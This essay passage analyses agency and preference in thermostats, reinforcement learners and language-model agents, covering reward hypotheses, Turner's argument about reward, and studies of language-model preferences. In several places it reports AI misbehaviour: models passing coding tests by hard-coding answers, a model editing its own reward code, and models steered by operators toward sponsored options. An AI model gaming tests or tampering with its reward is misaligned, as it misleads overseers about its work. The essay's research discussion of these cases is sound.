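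This becomes awkward when a system has the present structure of an agent but lacks the history. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Ludwig takes a similar case as evidence against Dretske, arguing that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his actions by his reasons.

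Ordinary manufacturing could raise the same problem. Suppose a company trains one thermostat and copies its estimates, 8 and 1, into a million others. The copies have learned nothing themselves, but each one heats before dawn because heating led to warm houses when the prototype did it. It seems reasonable to say that the copies inherit the prototype's goal. But the thermostat that learned from records also heats because heating warmed the house for another device, so it is hard to see why copying numbers should pass on a goal when copying behaviour does not. A system's history is a better guide to where a goal came from than to whether the system has one now.

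### Searching ahead with a model

The Q-learning thermostat stores a number for heating but no record that heating leads to a warm house. A different design would keep one table of what each action leads to and another of what each state is worth. Before acting, it would look up the result of heating, calculate −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and compare that with 1 for waiting. Researchers call this design *model-based*, because it uses a model of its environment, and Q-learning *model-free*.

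Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, quotes him as saying that they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". The fact that heating warms the house counts in favour of heating, and the model-based thermostat heats because that fact is in its table.

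Dung replies that this is only *goal-directed control*. A system has goal-directed control if it represents the value of outcomes separately from which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose what to do. A system with *habitual control* instead stores values for the actions themselves, as Q-learning does. Dung thinks acting for a reason takes more than either, because the reason has to belong to the system. A person's brain also calculates outcomes when it controls her muscles, but she can't notice or think about those calculations, and we don't usually call them her reasons.

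Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine in different ways and revise when it gets new evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without all this. He also assumes that none of this requires consciousness, which he admits is controversial.

Dung seems right that looking something up in a table falls short of what we expect when we ask a person for her reasons. But this shortfall matters more for responsibility than for preference. A toddler reaching for a biscuit cannot reflect on her reasons, yet she clearly prefers to have the biscuit.

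### Devaluing the warm house

As long as nothing changes, the model-based thermostat and the Q-learning one do the same thing every morning. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit in animals by changing what an outcome is worth to the animal, a procedure they call *devaluation*. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, the experimenters gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until those rats refused the pellets. Finally, the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets.

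A rat that presses less in this last stage must have combined its knowledge that the lever brings pellets with its separately learned disgust for them. The lever has to deliver nothing, because if pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from scratch that pressing has bad results, and even a pure habit would fade. After moderate training, the rats that had become averse to the pellets did press less. But Adams found that averse rats trained for much longer kept pressing for food they would no longer eat.

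We can run the same test on the two learning thermostats. Suppose both have trained until heating is worth 8 and waiting is worth 1. Then the family goes away, so a warm house is now worth 0. We start each device several times in a house that is already warm and give it no reward, so it learns about the change without heating. Then we return it to the cold house before dawn and watch its first choice.

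The model-based thermostat calculates −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 for heating, which is less than the 1 for waiting, and waits. The Q-learning thermostat still has 8 stored for heating, so it heats. Its estimate falls each time, from 8 to 3.5, then to 1.25 and then to 0.125, so it heats the empty house on three mornings and waits on the fourth. If its engineers had switched learning off before the test, it would heat the empty house every morning.

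On those three mornings, the device's estimate for the warm house is already 0, yet an observer who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that it preferred a warm empty house to saving fuel. Dung holds that habits still express preferences between states of the world, though only goal-directed control responds directly to what those states are worth. The Q-learning thermostat's habit expresses a preference that is out of date.

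This test can't be applied to an ordinary thermostat, because it has no separate value for a warm room that anyone could lower. Turning the dial down to 15 °C moves the switching points themselves. The heater then stays off at 18 °C, which may look like the result of devaluation, but the owner has changed the rule directly, so the device doesn't have to work out a new response.

A chess program that searches ahead would pass this test for goal-directed control. If its programmer swapped the scores for winning and losing, it would start playing to lose on its next move, without being told which moves lose. But Butlin would not count it as an agent if people wrote all its rules and scores by hand, because he thinks a system that plans with a model supplied by a programmer has little autonomy. The chess program shows that a system can have goal-directed control without learning, and the Q-learning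 thermostat shows that the reverse is also possible.

### Dung's five dimensions

Results like these support Dung's view that agency isn't a single quantity. He describes it by five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others:

- *goal-directedness*: aiming for certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances, and at a higher level, goal-directed control;
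- *autonomy*: starting to act without someone's prompting, and at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- *efficacy*: affecting the world without someone else's help;
- *planning*: making decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a goal, which at a minimum requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value;
- *intentionality*: acting for reasons.

Dung gives a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness, and reinforcement learners as minimal examples of autonomy (if they play games) and planning. The rest of this table applies his definitions to the three systems:

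| | Thermostat | Hand-written chess engine | Game-playing reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal | minimal, or high if it searches ahead | minimal, or high if it uses a model |
| Autonomy | starts by itself but learns nothing | waits for a position and learns nothing | acts unprompted and learns |
| Efficacy | high, since it heats a real room | none if a person moves the pieces | low, since its world is virtual |
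| Planning | none | none, since nothing it does is learned | at least minimal |
| Intentionality | none | none | probably none |

The thermostat scores higher on efficacy than both other systems. Dung accepts a similar result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He says they lack efficacy, though they score highly on the other dimensions. He may be right about agency, but efficacy has little to do with preference, because a person who can't move still prefers some things to others.

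The chess engine's score for planning is harder to accept, since the engine may look many moves ahead. Dung follows Butlin in counting sensitivity to instrumental value only if the system learned it, arguing that planning contributes to agency only if it is at least minimally flexible. But a chess engine can find good moves in positions nobody has seen, which is a kind of flexibility. The autonomy dimension already covers the engine's lack of learning, so it would be clearer not to count this against its planning as well.

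### Papers that deny the thermostat agency

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 set a stricter standard for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a thermostat merely reacts, because nothing inside it lets it evaluate alternatives or act on them. The paper sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their actions. It proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

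They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. Our thermostat belongs in Class II by their definitions, since it keeps track of whether the heater is on. The Q-learning thermostat is in Class III while it learns, but seems to drop back to Class II once its engineers freeze it. Butlin would still call the frozen thermostat an agent.

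Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that the thermostat lacks "significance appraisal". A system has this if it draws on more than its current input and weighs how much a situation matters, instead of testing a fixed rule. The thermostat keeps its set point in memory but only compares the temperature with it. Ferreira also excludes chatbots without persistent memory, but includes a program that learns a game by playing against itself. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) is stricter, requiring multi-step planning and goals that adapt to the environment. The second requirement would exclude even the model-based thermostat if its rewards never changed.

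*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measurable condition for choice: knowing the state must leave some uncertainty about the action. Our thermostat fails if the state includes both the room's temperature and whether the heater is on, because its table then determines every action. It passes if the state includes only the temperature, since at 20 °C the heater may be on or off. The condition also gives odd results. A thermostat that has learned to heat on every cold morning no longer has a choice in this sense, but a heater that someone controls by tossing a coin does.

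In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) most directly require a system to compare alternatives. They say that an agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. For example, a person deciding whether to walk to campus weighs the exercise against the risk of rain. But they allow that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and say they aren't trying to explain what makes a thermostat agent-like in a broad sense.

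So their paper defines a stronger kind of agency and does not dispute the minimal claim. Nor do the others, even where they sound like refutations. Kagan and colleagues appeal to the intuition that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent. That intuition is evidence of how people use the word "agent", but it doesn't show that the thermostat lacks a ranking of states that its actions reflect.

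These papers raise one possible problem for the minimal claim. The claim is about systems that *select* actions, and a thermostat selects nothing if selecting means comparing alternatives. But Poole and Mackworth need only a looser sense, in which a device selects an action if it could produce more than one and its situation determines which. Anyone who uses the word that way should say so, because a homeowner told that her thermostat "selects" when to heat might reasonably expect it to stop heating once the family has left.

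## Where the preferences are in a reinforcement learning system

An engineer set the rewards for the thermostat that learned to heat before dawn, but the thermostat learned its own estimates of what heating was worth. Someone looking for its preferences could examine either the rewards or the estimates, and the two can differ.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook supplies much of the field's vocabulary, place the reward outside the agent. As Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, their framework defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will, which can include parts of its own body. The reward belongs to the environment even if the circuit that computes it is in the same casing as the agent. They draw the boundary there because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward to any number would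 have no task left. The boundary depends on what the agent controls rather than what it knows, so a thermostat could contain a full description of its reward function and still be unable to alter it.

If a system's preferences are its reward function, then by this definition they are outside the agent. We could instead define the agent as the whole machine, but it would then contain both the reward function and several other things that could equally well be called its preferences.

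### Four places to look

There are at least four candidates:

- the *reward function*, which scores each step of experience;
- the *learned values*, which are the system's own estimates of how much reward will follow;
- the ranking that its *policy* reveals, as a shopper's choices reveal hers;
- a *represented goal*, if some part of the system stands for an outcome and helps to steer behaviour towards it.

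A small change to the learning thermostat shows that the reward and the device's learned estimates can rank actions differently. Suppose the engineer measures warmth at breakfast with a sensor in the hall, which is the device's only source of information about the house. The device has trained with the boiler until its estimates are 8 for heating and 1 for waiting, and it no longer explores. Then someone connects a small heater that blows warm air onto the sensor. Running this heater carries a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, leaves the house cold and still earns the reward of 10. With the same discount of 0.9, running it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9. But the device has never used the small heater, so its estimate for that action is still 0.

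| Where we look | Ranked highest | Below that |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | small heater (8.9) | boiler (8), then waiting (1) |
| Learned values | boiler (8) | waiting (1), then small heater (0) |
| Policy | boiler | no order between the other two |
| Represented goal | none | none |

The bottom row is empty because the device attaches numbers to its actions and readings, but no part of it represents an outcome to aim at. A model-based device would have an entry for "warm" among its outcomes, but it would be hard to say whether that entry represented a warm house or a warm sensor, since in training the two always occurred together.

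The engineer wanted a warm house, so the device's values and policy match her wishes better than her own reward function does. That would change if the device explored. Over four mornings with the small heater, its estimate for that heater would rise from 0 to 4.45, 6.68, 7.79 and then 8.34. It would then prefer the small heater to the boiler and leave the family cold. The policy is therefore a better guide than the reward function to what the device will do tomorrow, but the reward function better predicts where training will end if the device tries everything.

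An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so the only candidates for preferences are the ranking its switching reveals and, if a switching point can represent a temperature, a goal.

### A preference that no reward function expresses

Many researchers would start with the reward function anyway, because they think any goal can be expressed as one. In 2004 Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose, we can think of it as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if he and Sutton were both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

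The hypothesis concerns whether a goal can be expressed as a reward function. Even if it is true, a system trained on a reward function may not have the goal it expresses.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learner who does whatever earns the most reward, and ask whether she can always find a reward function that gets him to do it. They allow her only *Markov* reward functions, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on anything earlier.

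Alice can specify a task by listing the policies she would accept. A reward function expresses her list if, from the starting state, every policy on it earns more than every policy off it. Abel and colleagues prove that some lists, in some environments, have no such reward function. They prove the same for tasks that Alice specifies by ranking policies or courses of events.

DeepMind (2021) illustrates the theorem with a robot that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise move is good depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward function does not take that as an input.

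A smaller case is easy to prove. Suppose a heating system alternates between two states, morning and evening. In each state it runs either the left radiator (L) or the right one (R), and its choice doesn't affect which state comes next. The family doesn't mind which radiator runs, as long as it is the same one morning and evening. So LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not, where the first letter is the morning's choice.

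Abel and colleagues calculate a policy's value by multiplying each reward by the discounted number of times the policy will collect it. Let *m* be the discounted number of mornings and *e* the discounted number of evenings. These are the same for all four policies, because the choice of radiator never changes what comes next. So

*V*(LL) = *m* · *r*(morning, L) + *e* · *r*(evening, L)

*V*(RR) = *m* · *r*(morning, R) + *e* · *r*(evening, R)

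*V*(LR) = *m* · *r*(morning, L) + *e* · *r*(evening, R)

*V*(RL) = *m* · *r*(morning, R) + *e* · *r*(evening, L).

The values of LL and RR add up to the same four terms as the values of LR and RL, so

*V*(LL) + *V*(RR) = *V*(LR) + *V*(RL).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. It never is, so no Markov reward function expresses what the family wants.

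With a discount of 0.9 and a start in the morning, *m* is about 5.26 and *e* about 4.74. A reward of 1 for using the left radiator at either time gives LL a value of 10, LR 5.26, RL 4.74 and RR 0. Any reward we add to raise RR's value also raises the value of one of the unacceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite example, in which the system should take a different action in each state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general explanation. Any Markov reward function yields a list of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from these lists. So if two policies are optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward function makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

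Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Reinforcement learning can still capture the family's wish about the radiators. If the evening state records which radiator ran that morning, the engineer can give a reward of 1 for matching it. But the theorem does show that a preference can be perfectly coherent and still not correspond to any reward function over the states that someone happened to choose. This counts against treating a preference and a reward function as the same thing.

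### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues investigate exactly which preferences a Markov reward function can express. They start from preferences between *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over histories exists, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward depends on everything that has happened, so computing it would generally require remembering the whole history.

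To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step in front of any two histories multiply the difference in value between them by the discount, γ (gamma), a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The step can therefore shrink or erase the difference, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

Suppose one history has a utility of 10 and another a utility of 4, and we add to the start of each a step with a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Their utilities are then −1 + 9 = 8 and −1 + 3.6 = 2.6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 × 6.

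Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles rather than utilities. In the simplest version, where γ is always 1, someone faces an even chance of two histories, one of which will begin with an extra step. The axiom requires her not to care which history gets the extra step, even if she much prefers one history to the other, because her chance of going through the step is the same either way.

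They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, ranks everything in the same order. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) adapt the axiom to the more familiar case of a constant discount.

The family with two radiators violates the fifth axiom. In the evening they prefer whichever radiator they used that morning, so changing the first step reverses their ranking of the same two evening options.

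An aversion to risk can also violate this axiom. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, a system first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. Someone who would give up more than 2 units of average reward to avoid each unit of variance prefers the steady total, so the right choice depends on the first reward. Other goals violate the older axioms. If the aim is to maximize reward while keeping some average cost within a limit, mixing two options with the same third option can reverse the preference between them, which violates Independence.

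The theorem is the most precise answer we have to the question of when a preference can be expressed as a reward, but it doesn't determine whose preference it is. Bowling and colleagues apply the same mathematics to an agent with desires of its own and to a designer who has a goal for a separate learner and may observe more than the learner does.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a single reward, such as 7, means nothing by itself. They compare reward functions to sentences, which have a form (*syntax*) and a meaning (*semantics*), and propose that the meaning of a reward function is a preference between policies.

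Two different reward functions can express the same preference. If the engineer doubled all of the thermostat's rewards, the ranking of policies would stay the same, as with any rescaled utility function. The ranking also depends on the rule for combining rewards over time, so the same rewards can express opposite preferences. With the thermostat's rewards, heating ranks above waiting at a discount factor of 0.9 but would rank below it at a factor under 0.2.

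Some changes to a reward function look harmless but alter which behaviour it favours. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also rewards herself for each day on which she beats the previous day's time. Her best plan is then to alternate forever between improving and slipping back. If she loses as much reward for slipping back as she gains for improving, the extra rewards no longer change what is best in the long run. In 1999 Ng and colleagues worked out the general form that extra rewards must have to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

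(Abel and Ho's informal statement of the 2021 theorem is slightly too strong, since it says that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function expresses. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.)

Their proposal explains why the family's wish can be a real preference even though one notation cannot express it. Abel and Ho list other notations that can express more, including temporal logic, which can state requirements about the order of events. But whoever follows instructions written in a notation may not share the preferences they express. A shopping list expresses what its writer wants for dinner, and the person who takes it to the shop may want something else. To find out whether the learner shares the preference that its reward function expresses, we have to look at how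 the rewards affected the learner.

### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards shape a neural network without becoming the thing the network wants. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses the reward without the task over the task without the reward. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not generally turn neural networks into reward optimizers.

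In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network. At that moment, the network is recognising trash and moving the robot's arm, so Turner expects the update to strengthen those processes. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because the updates have never strengthened acting for the button's sake. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would make it care about the button instead.

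Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting rewards. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, yet it did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

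Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these proofs don't apply to real systems, because they rely on far more exploration than a real system could survive. Four mornings with the small heater were enough to change the thermostat's preference, but without exploration it would never have used the small heater at all.

Turner also claims that reward should not be understood as a kind of utility function, because its effect is to "chisel cognitive grooves" into a network. This is compatible with Abel and Ho's view, though it may seem to contradict it. An exam mark expresses the examiner's judgement of an essay, and it also changes how the student writes the next one. Likewise, an engineer can choose rewards to express what she wants, even though in training they only cause updates to the network.

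### The replies to Turner

Turner now defends a narrower claim than the title of his essay suggests. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. A device that plans by looking up rewards in a table does aim at reward, or at least at what the table lists as rewarding. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal reward maximiser, would seize control of its own reward.

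Part of the disagreement is about the word "target". *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the learning process that changes a system from the process by which it chooses actions. Both run at once in people, but only the second continues in a system that stops learning before people use it. A textbook that describes reinforcement learning as maximising reward may therefore be right about the learning but wrong about what the trained system is trying to do.

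Critics had a stronger objection, which was that Turner's argument about the red object assumes that reward and task completion always go together in training. In practice, graders make mistakes and tests have gaps. In those cases, a system that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will get more reward than one that just does the task, so training should favour it. This seems right, provided that the system meets such cases in training and can tell what the grader will reward. The outcome then depends on how good the grading is, which can't be settled by analysing the word "reward".

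Language models weaken Turner's case further. His robot starts with no thoughts about reward that an update could strengthen, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in the 2022 essay that pretraining would change the starting point in ways he had not analysed, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

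### Learned goals

Experiments from the same year showed that a network can learn to pursue something other than what it is rewarded for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the networks often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another game, keys opened chests, and only the chests brought rewards. Networks trained on levels where keys were scarce collected more keys than they could use on levels where keys were plentiful.

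We would expect these results from Turner's argument, since the end of the level had accompanied every reward. They don't show that the networks represented a goal, because a network that had learned only "run right and jump over things" would behave much the same. To distinguish this rule from a goal of reaching the end, an experimenter would have to change the levels so that running right no longer led there, or find and alter a part of the network that represented the end of the level.

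Language models provide more recent evidence. The language model that went after useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes behaved rather like Langosco's networks. Models trained to program by reinforcement learning have also passed tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code.

If a model's code gets the reward without doing the task, the model isn't necessarily a reward optimizer. It might want the reward, it might want the tests to pass, or it might just have a habit of taking shortcuts that worked before, and any of these would produce the same code. Even if the model writes that it is trying to get a high reward, that wouldn't settle the matter, because people use such phrases loosely and the model learned to write from people.

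A more direct test is to give the system access to the reward itself. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a language model in stages from flattering users to editing the code that computed its own reward. The model edited the reward in well under 1% of the trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but the model had never been rewarded for such edits before the test, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if they had been rewarded during training, or what more capable models do.

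### "Policy" or "agent"

Turner thinks the field's vocabulary encourages people to assume that trained networks are agents. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), he recommends calling a trained network a *policy*, which means only that it maps observations to probabilities of actions. He compares calling it an agent before knowing how it works to a detective calling a suspect the criminal. Researchers were already using the word "agent" in 1995, long before anyone could study whether reinforcement learning makes large neural networks plan. He is happy to call a network's workings agentic once there is evidence that it searches ahead for ways to reach a goal it represents, and he leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning encourages this.

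Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves, and one component of that search already has the name "policy network", so it would be confusing to call the whole program a policy.
- Several agents in one simulation can share a single policy, so the two words are not interchangeable.
- A policy is a function, and a function on paper doesn't act. Only a system that runs the function repeatedly, with inputs and outputs connected to a real or simulated world, could be an agent.
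- Rewards are often rare and come late, so a network has to learn long chains of useful steps to earn any. This leaves more room for goals to develop than training on the next word of a text, which corrects every single output.

The distinction between a function and a system that runs it seems the most useful of these because it applies to every candidate in this debate. A file of network weights doesn't prefer anything until something runs it. Turner's advice is sound for anyone who takes "agent" to imply plans and wishes. But if an agent is just a system that takes in information and selects actions, as it is for Poole and Mackworth, then a running policy is an agent, but whether it plans or wants anything is still an open question.

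### Reward and desire

Some philosophers give reward a much larger role in wanting than Turner does. Haas describes the *reward theory of desire*, which Timothy Schroeder put forward in 2004 and later developed with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward. In humans this happens in the brain's dopamine system. Schroeder and Arpaly claim that desires turned out to be states of the reward system, just as water turned out to be H₂O. Unlike theories that tie desire to action, this one can explain desires about the past, which no action could satisfy.

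Schroeder's theory covers only what people want for its own sake. To cover the rest, Haas proposes a *valuational* theory, in which desiring something means unconsciously assigning it either reward or expected value. In her example, drinking coffee is rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but we want to do it too, because it leads to the coffee and so has a high expected value.

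These theories are about organisms, but they can also be applied to machines. If engineers switch off a thermostat's learning, nothing counts as a reward, because no signal updates anything. On Schroeder's theory, the thermostat would then seem to have no desires, while on Haas's it could keep a desire to run the boiler, since it still stores a value of 8 for doing so. A network that learned its policy directly, without estimating any values, would have no desires on either theory once training had stopped, even if it behaved exactly like the thermostat. Someone who thinks desires are inner states can accept this result, but someone who only wants to predict the two machines has no reason to distinguish them.

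Both theories, when applied to animals, also have to explain where rewards come from. A video game gives its player points, but something in an animal's brain has to turn a sensation, such as the taste of an apple, into a reward. Haas reports a suggestion by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that people set themselves goals, such as getting married, and that reward measures how far away the goal still is. A person would then be rather like a thermostat that chooses its own set point, and her goals would come before her rewards.

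In the conference talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that this leads to a regress. People presumably learn their goals, but learning needs something to aim at, and the goals were supposed to provide that. If reward instead consists of inborn signals from things like food, sex and injury, then science and love would be worth pursuing only as means to more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them.

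His own view is that reward signals are evidence. When a person looks at a tree, light on her retina gives her information about the tree's distance, but she perceives the distance, not the state of her retina. In the same way, he argues, the pleasure of eating gives the mind evidence about a quantity he calls *basic value*, and the mind tries to achieve basic value, not the pleasure. An artificially produced reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person can disregard it once she knows where it came from. Reasoning can also directly correct the mind's estimate of basic value, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

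A thermostat on this plan would need to represent the warmth of the house separately from the reading in the hall. If it had blown warm air onto its own sensor, it would stop treating the reading as evidence about the house and would run the boiler. The Q-learning thermostat can't do this because it has only the reading. De Font-Reaulx points out that learning under this approach still works if the signals are right on average, but fails if they mislead systematically, as sweetness does when the aim is to eat healthily.

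It is less clear what a machine's reward signals would be evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and he says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. For example, a man could organise his life around holiness even if holiness did not exist. In an ordinary reinforcement learning system, only the reward and the estimates derived from it play that role. An engineer could add another quantity, such as the true warmth of the house, and have the system treat its rewards as evidence of it, but she would have chosen that quantity herself.

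## Applying the tests to language model agents

Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel room in Hong Kong for Tuesday, and a program built on a language model finds one and books it. The model is a neural network trained to continue text and follow instructions. The program gives the model the traveller's request and instructions from the company that runs the service. When the model writes a command to search or book, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input.

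At least three things could be the system whose preferences we are looking for. One is the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produced. Another is the model running on a particular *prompt*, all the text it is given. A third is the whole program, with its booking tools and its memory of earlier trips. Weights stored on a disk don't select anything. A model that answers one question and stops is like the pocket calculator, since its answer doesn't change what it reads next. But if the whole program books a hotel's last room, its next search will show that the hotel is full.

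### One set of weights, many apparent preferences

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models choose between two hotel rooms for a user, in 240 different pairs. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The researchers fitted a utility function to each model's choices and compared the effect of each feature with the effect of price. This gives the extra amount the model would apparently pay for that feature. Here are the results, in Hong Kong dollars, for access to the hotel's club:

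| | Nothing about the user | Student on a tight budget | Business traveller whose company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | always took the cheaper room | 92,562 |
| Human guests, from a 2015 survey | 437 (all guests) | 411 (leisure) | 513 (business) |

We shouldn't take the largest figures literally. The rooms cost between $1,600 and $3,200 a night, so no choice could have shown that Gemini would pay $92,562 extra. Once the company was paying, price presumably had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, and dividing by that near-zero effect gives an enormous result.

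Past bookings had a similar effect. When the prompt listed three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the apparent value of club access rose six- to tenfold. Giving a model a memory of past trips can therefore change its apparent preferences.

The models may still have stable preferences despite these shifts. A good human travel agent also books cheap rooms for students, and we would say that she consistently prefers to give clients what they want. But this doesn't explain all the shifts. When Reusens and colleagues cut the prompt's description of what the club offered, the club's value to Llama fell from 1,874 to 864. Several smaller models picked whichever room came first, so their choices revealed hardly any preference about rooms.

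The operator's instructions also affect what a model recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. In the paper's own tests, the most effective of four requests a user could add cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

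The weights were the same in every column of the table, so the question "How much does GPT-4o value club access?" has a single answer only for a given prompt. The way that answer varies from prompt to prompt is a property of the weights.

### Forced choices between outcomes

A model might still have preferences of its own that show when nobody tells it whom to serve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model pairs of these outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders.

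They then fitted a *Thurstonian* utility model, which gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If a system's preferences go round in circles, no set of averages will fit them well.

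Utility functions fit the answers of larger models better. Larger models answered more decisively, and the largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

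Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values are disturbing. For example, they calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived such rates from curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a utility gap of only 2.3 times that slope produces a ten-to-one ratio, so the ratios are much less certain than the ranking of the countries.

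This is a far more demanding test of revealed preference than any we could apply to the thermostat, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and the ranking could have failed to predict new choices. It predicted them less well in small models. But the models never received what they chose, and Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as asking for stated preferences.

### Order, wording and language

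Even large models sometimes answer "A" regardless of which outcome is listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Yet it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they averaged the answers across both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, the utility model predicted other choices much better.

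This is a good reply to the objection that order effects make the answers meaningless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. It might instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap between them. Adding a single dollar could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, but jumps of thousands of dollars are too large to do so.

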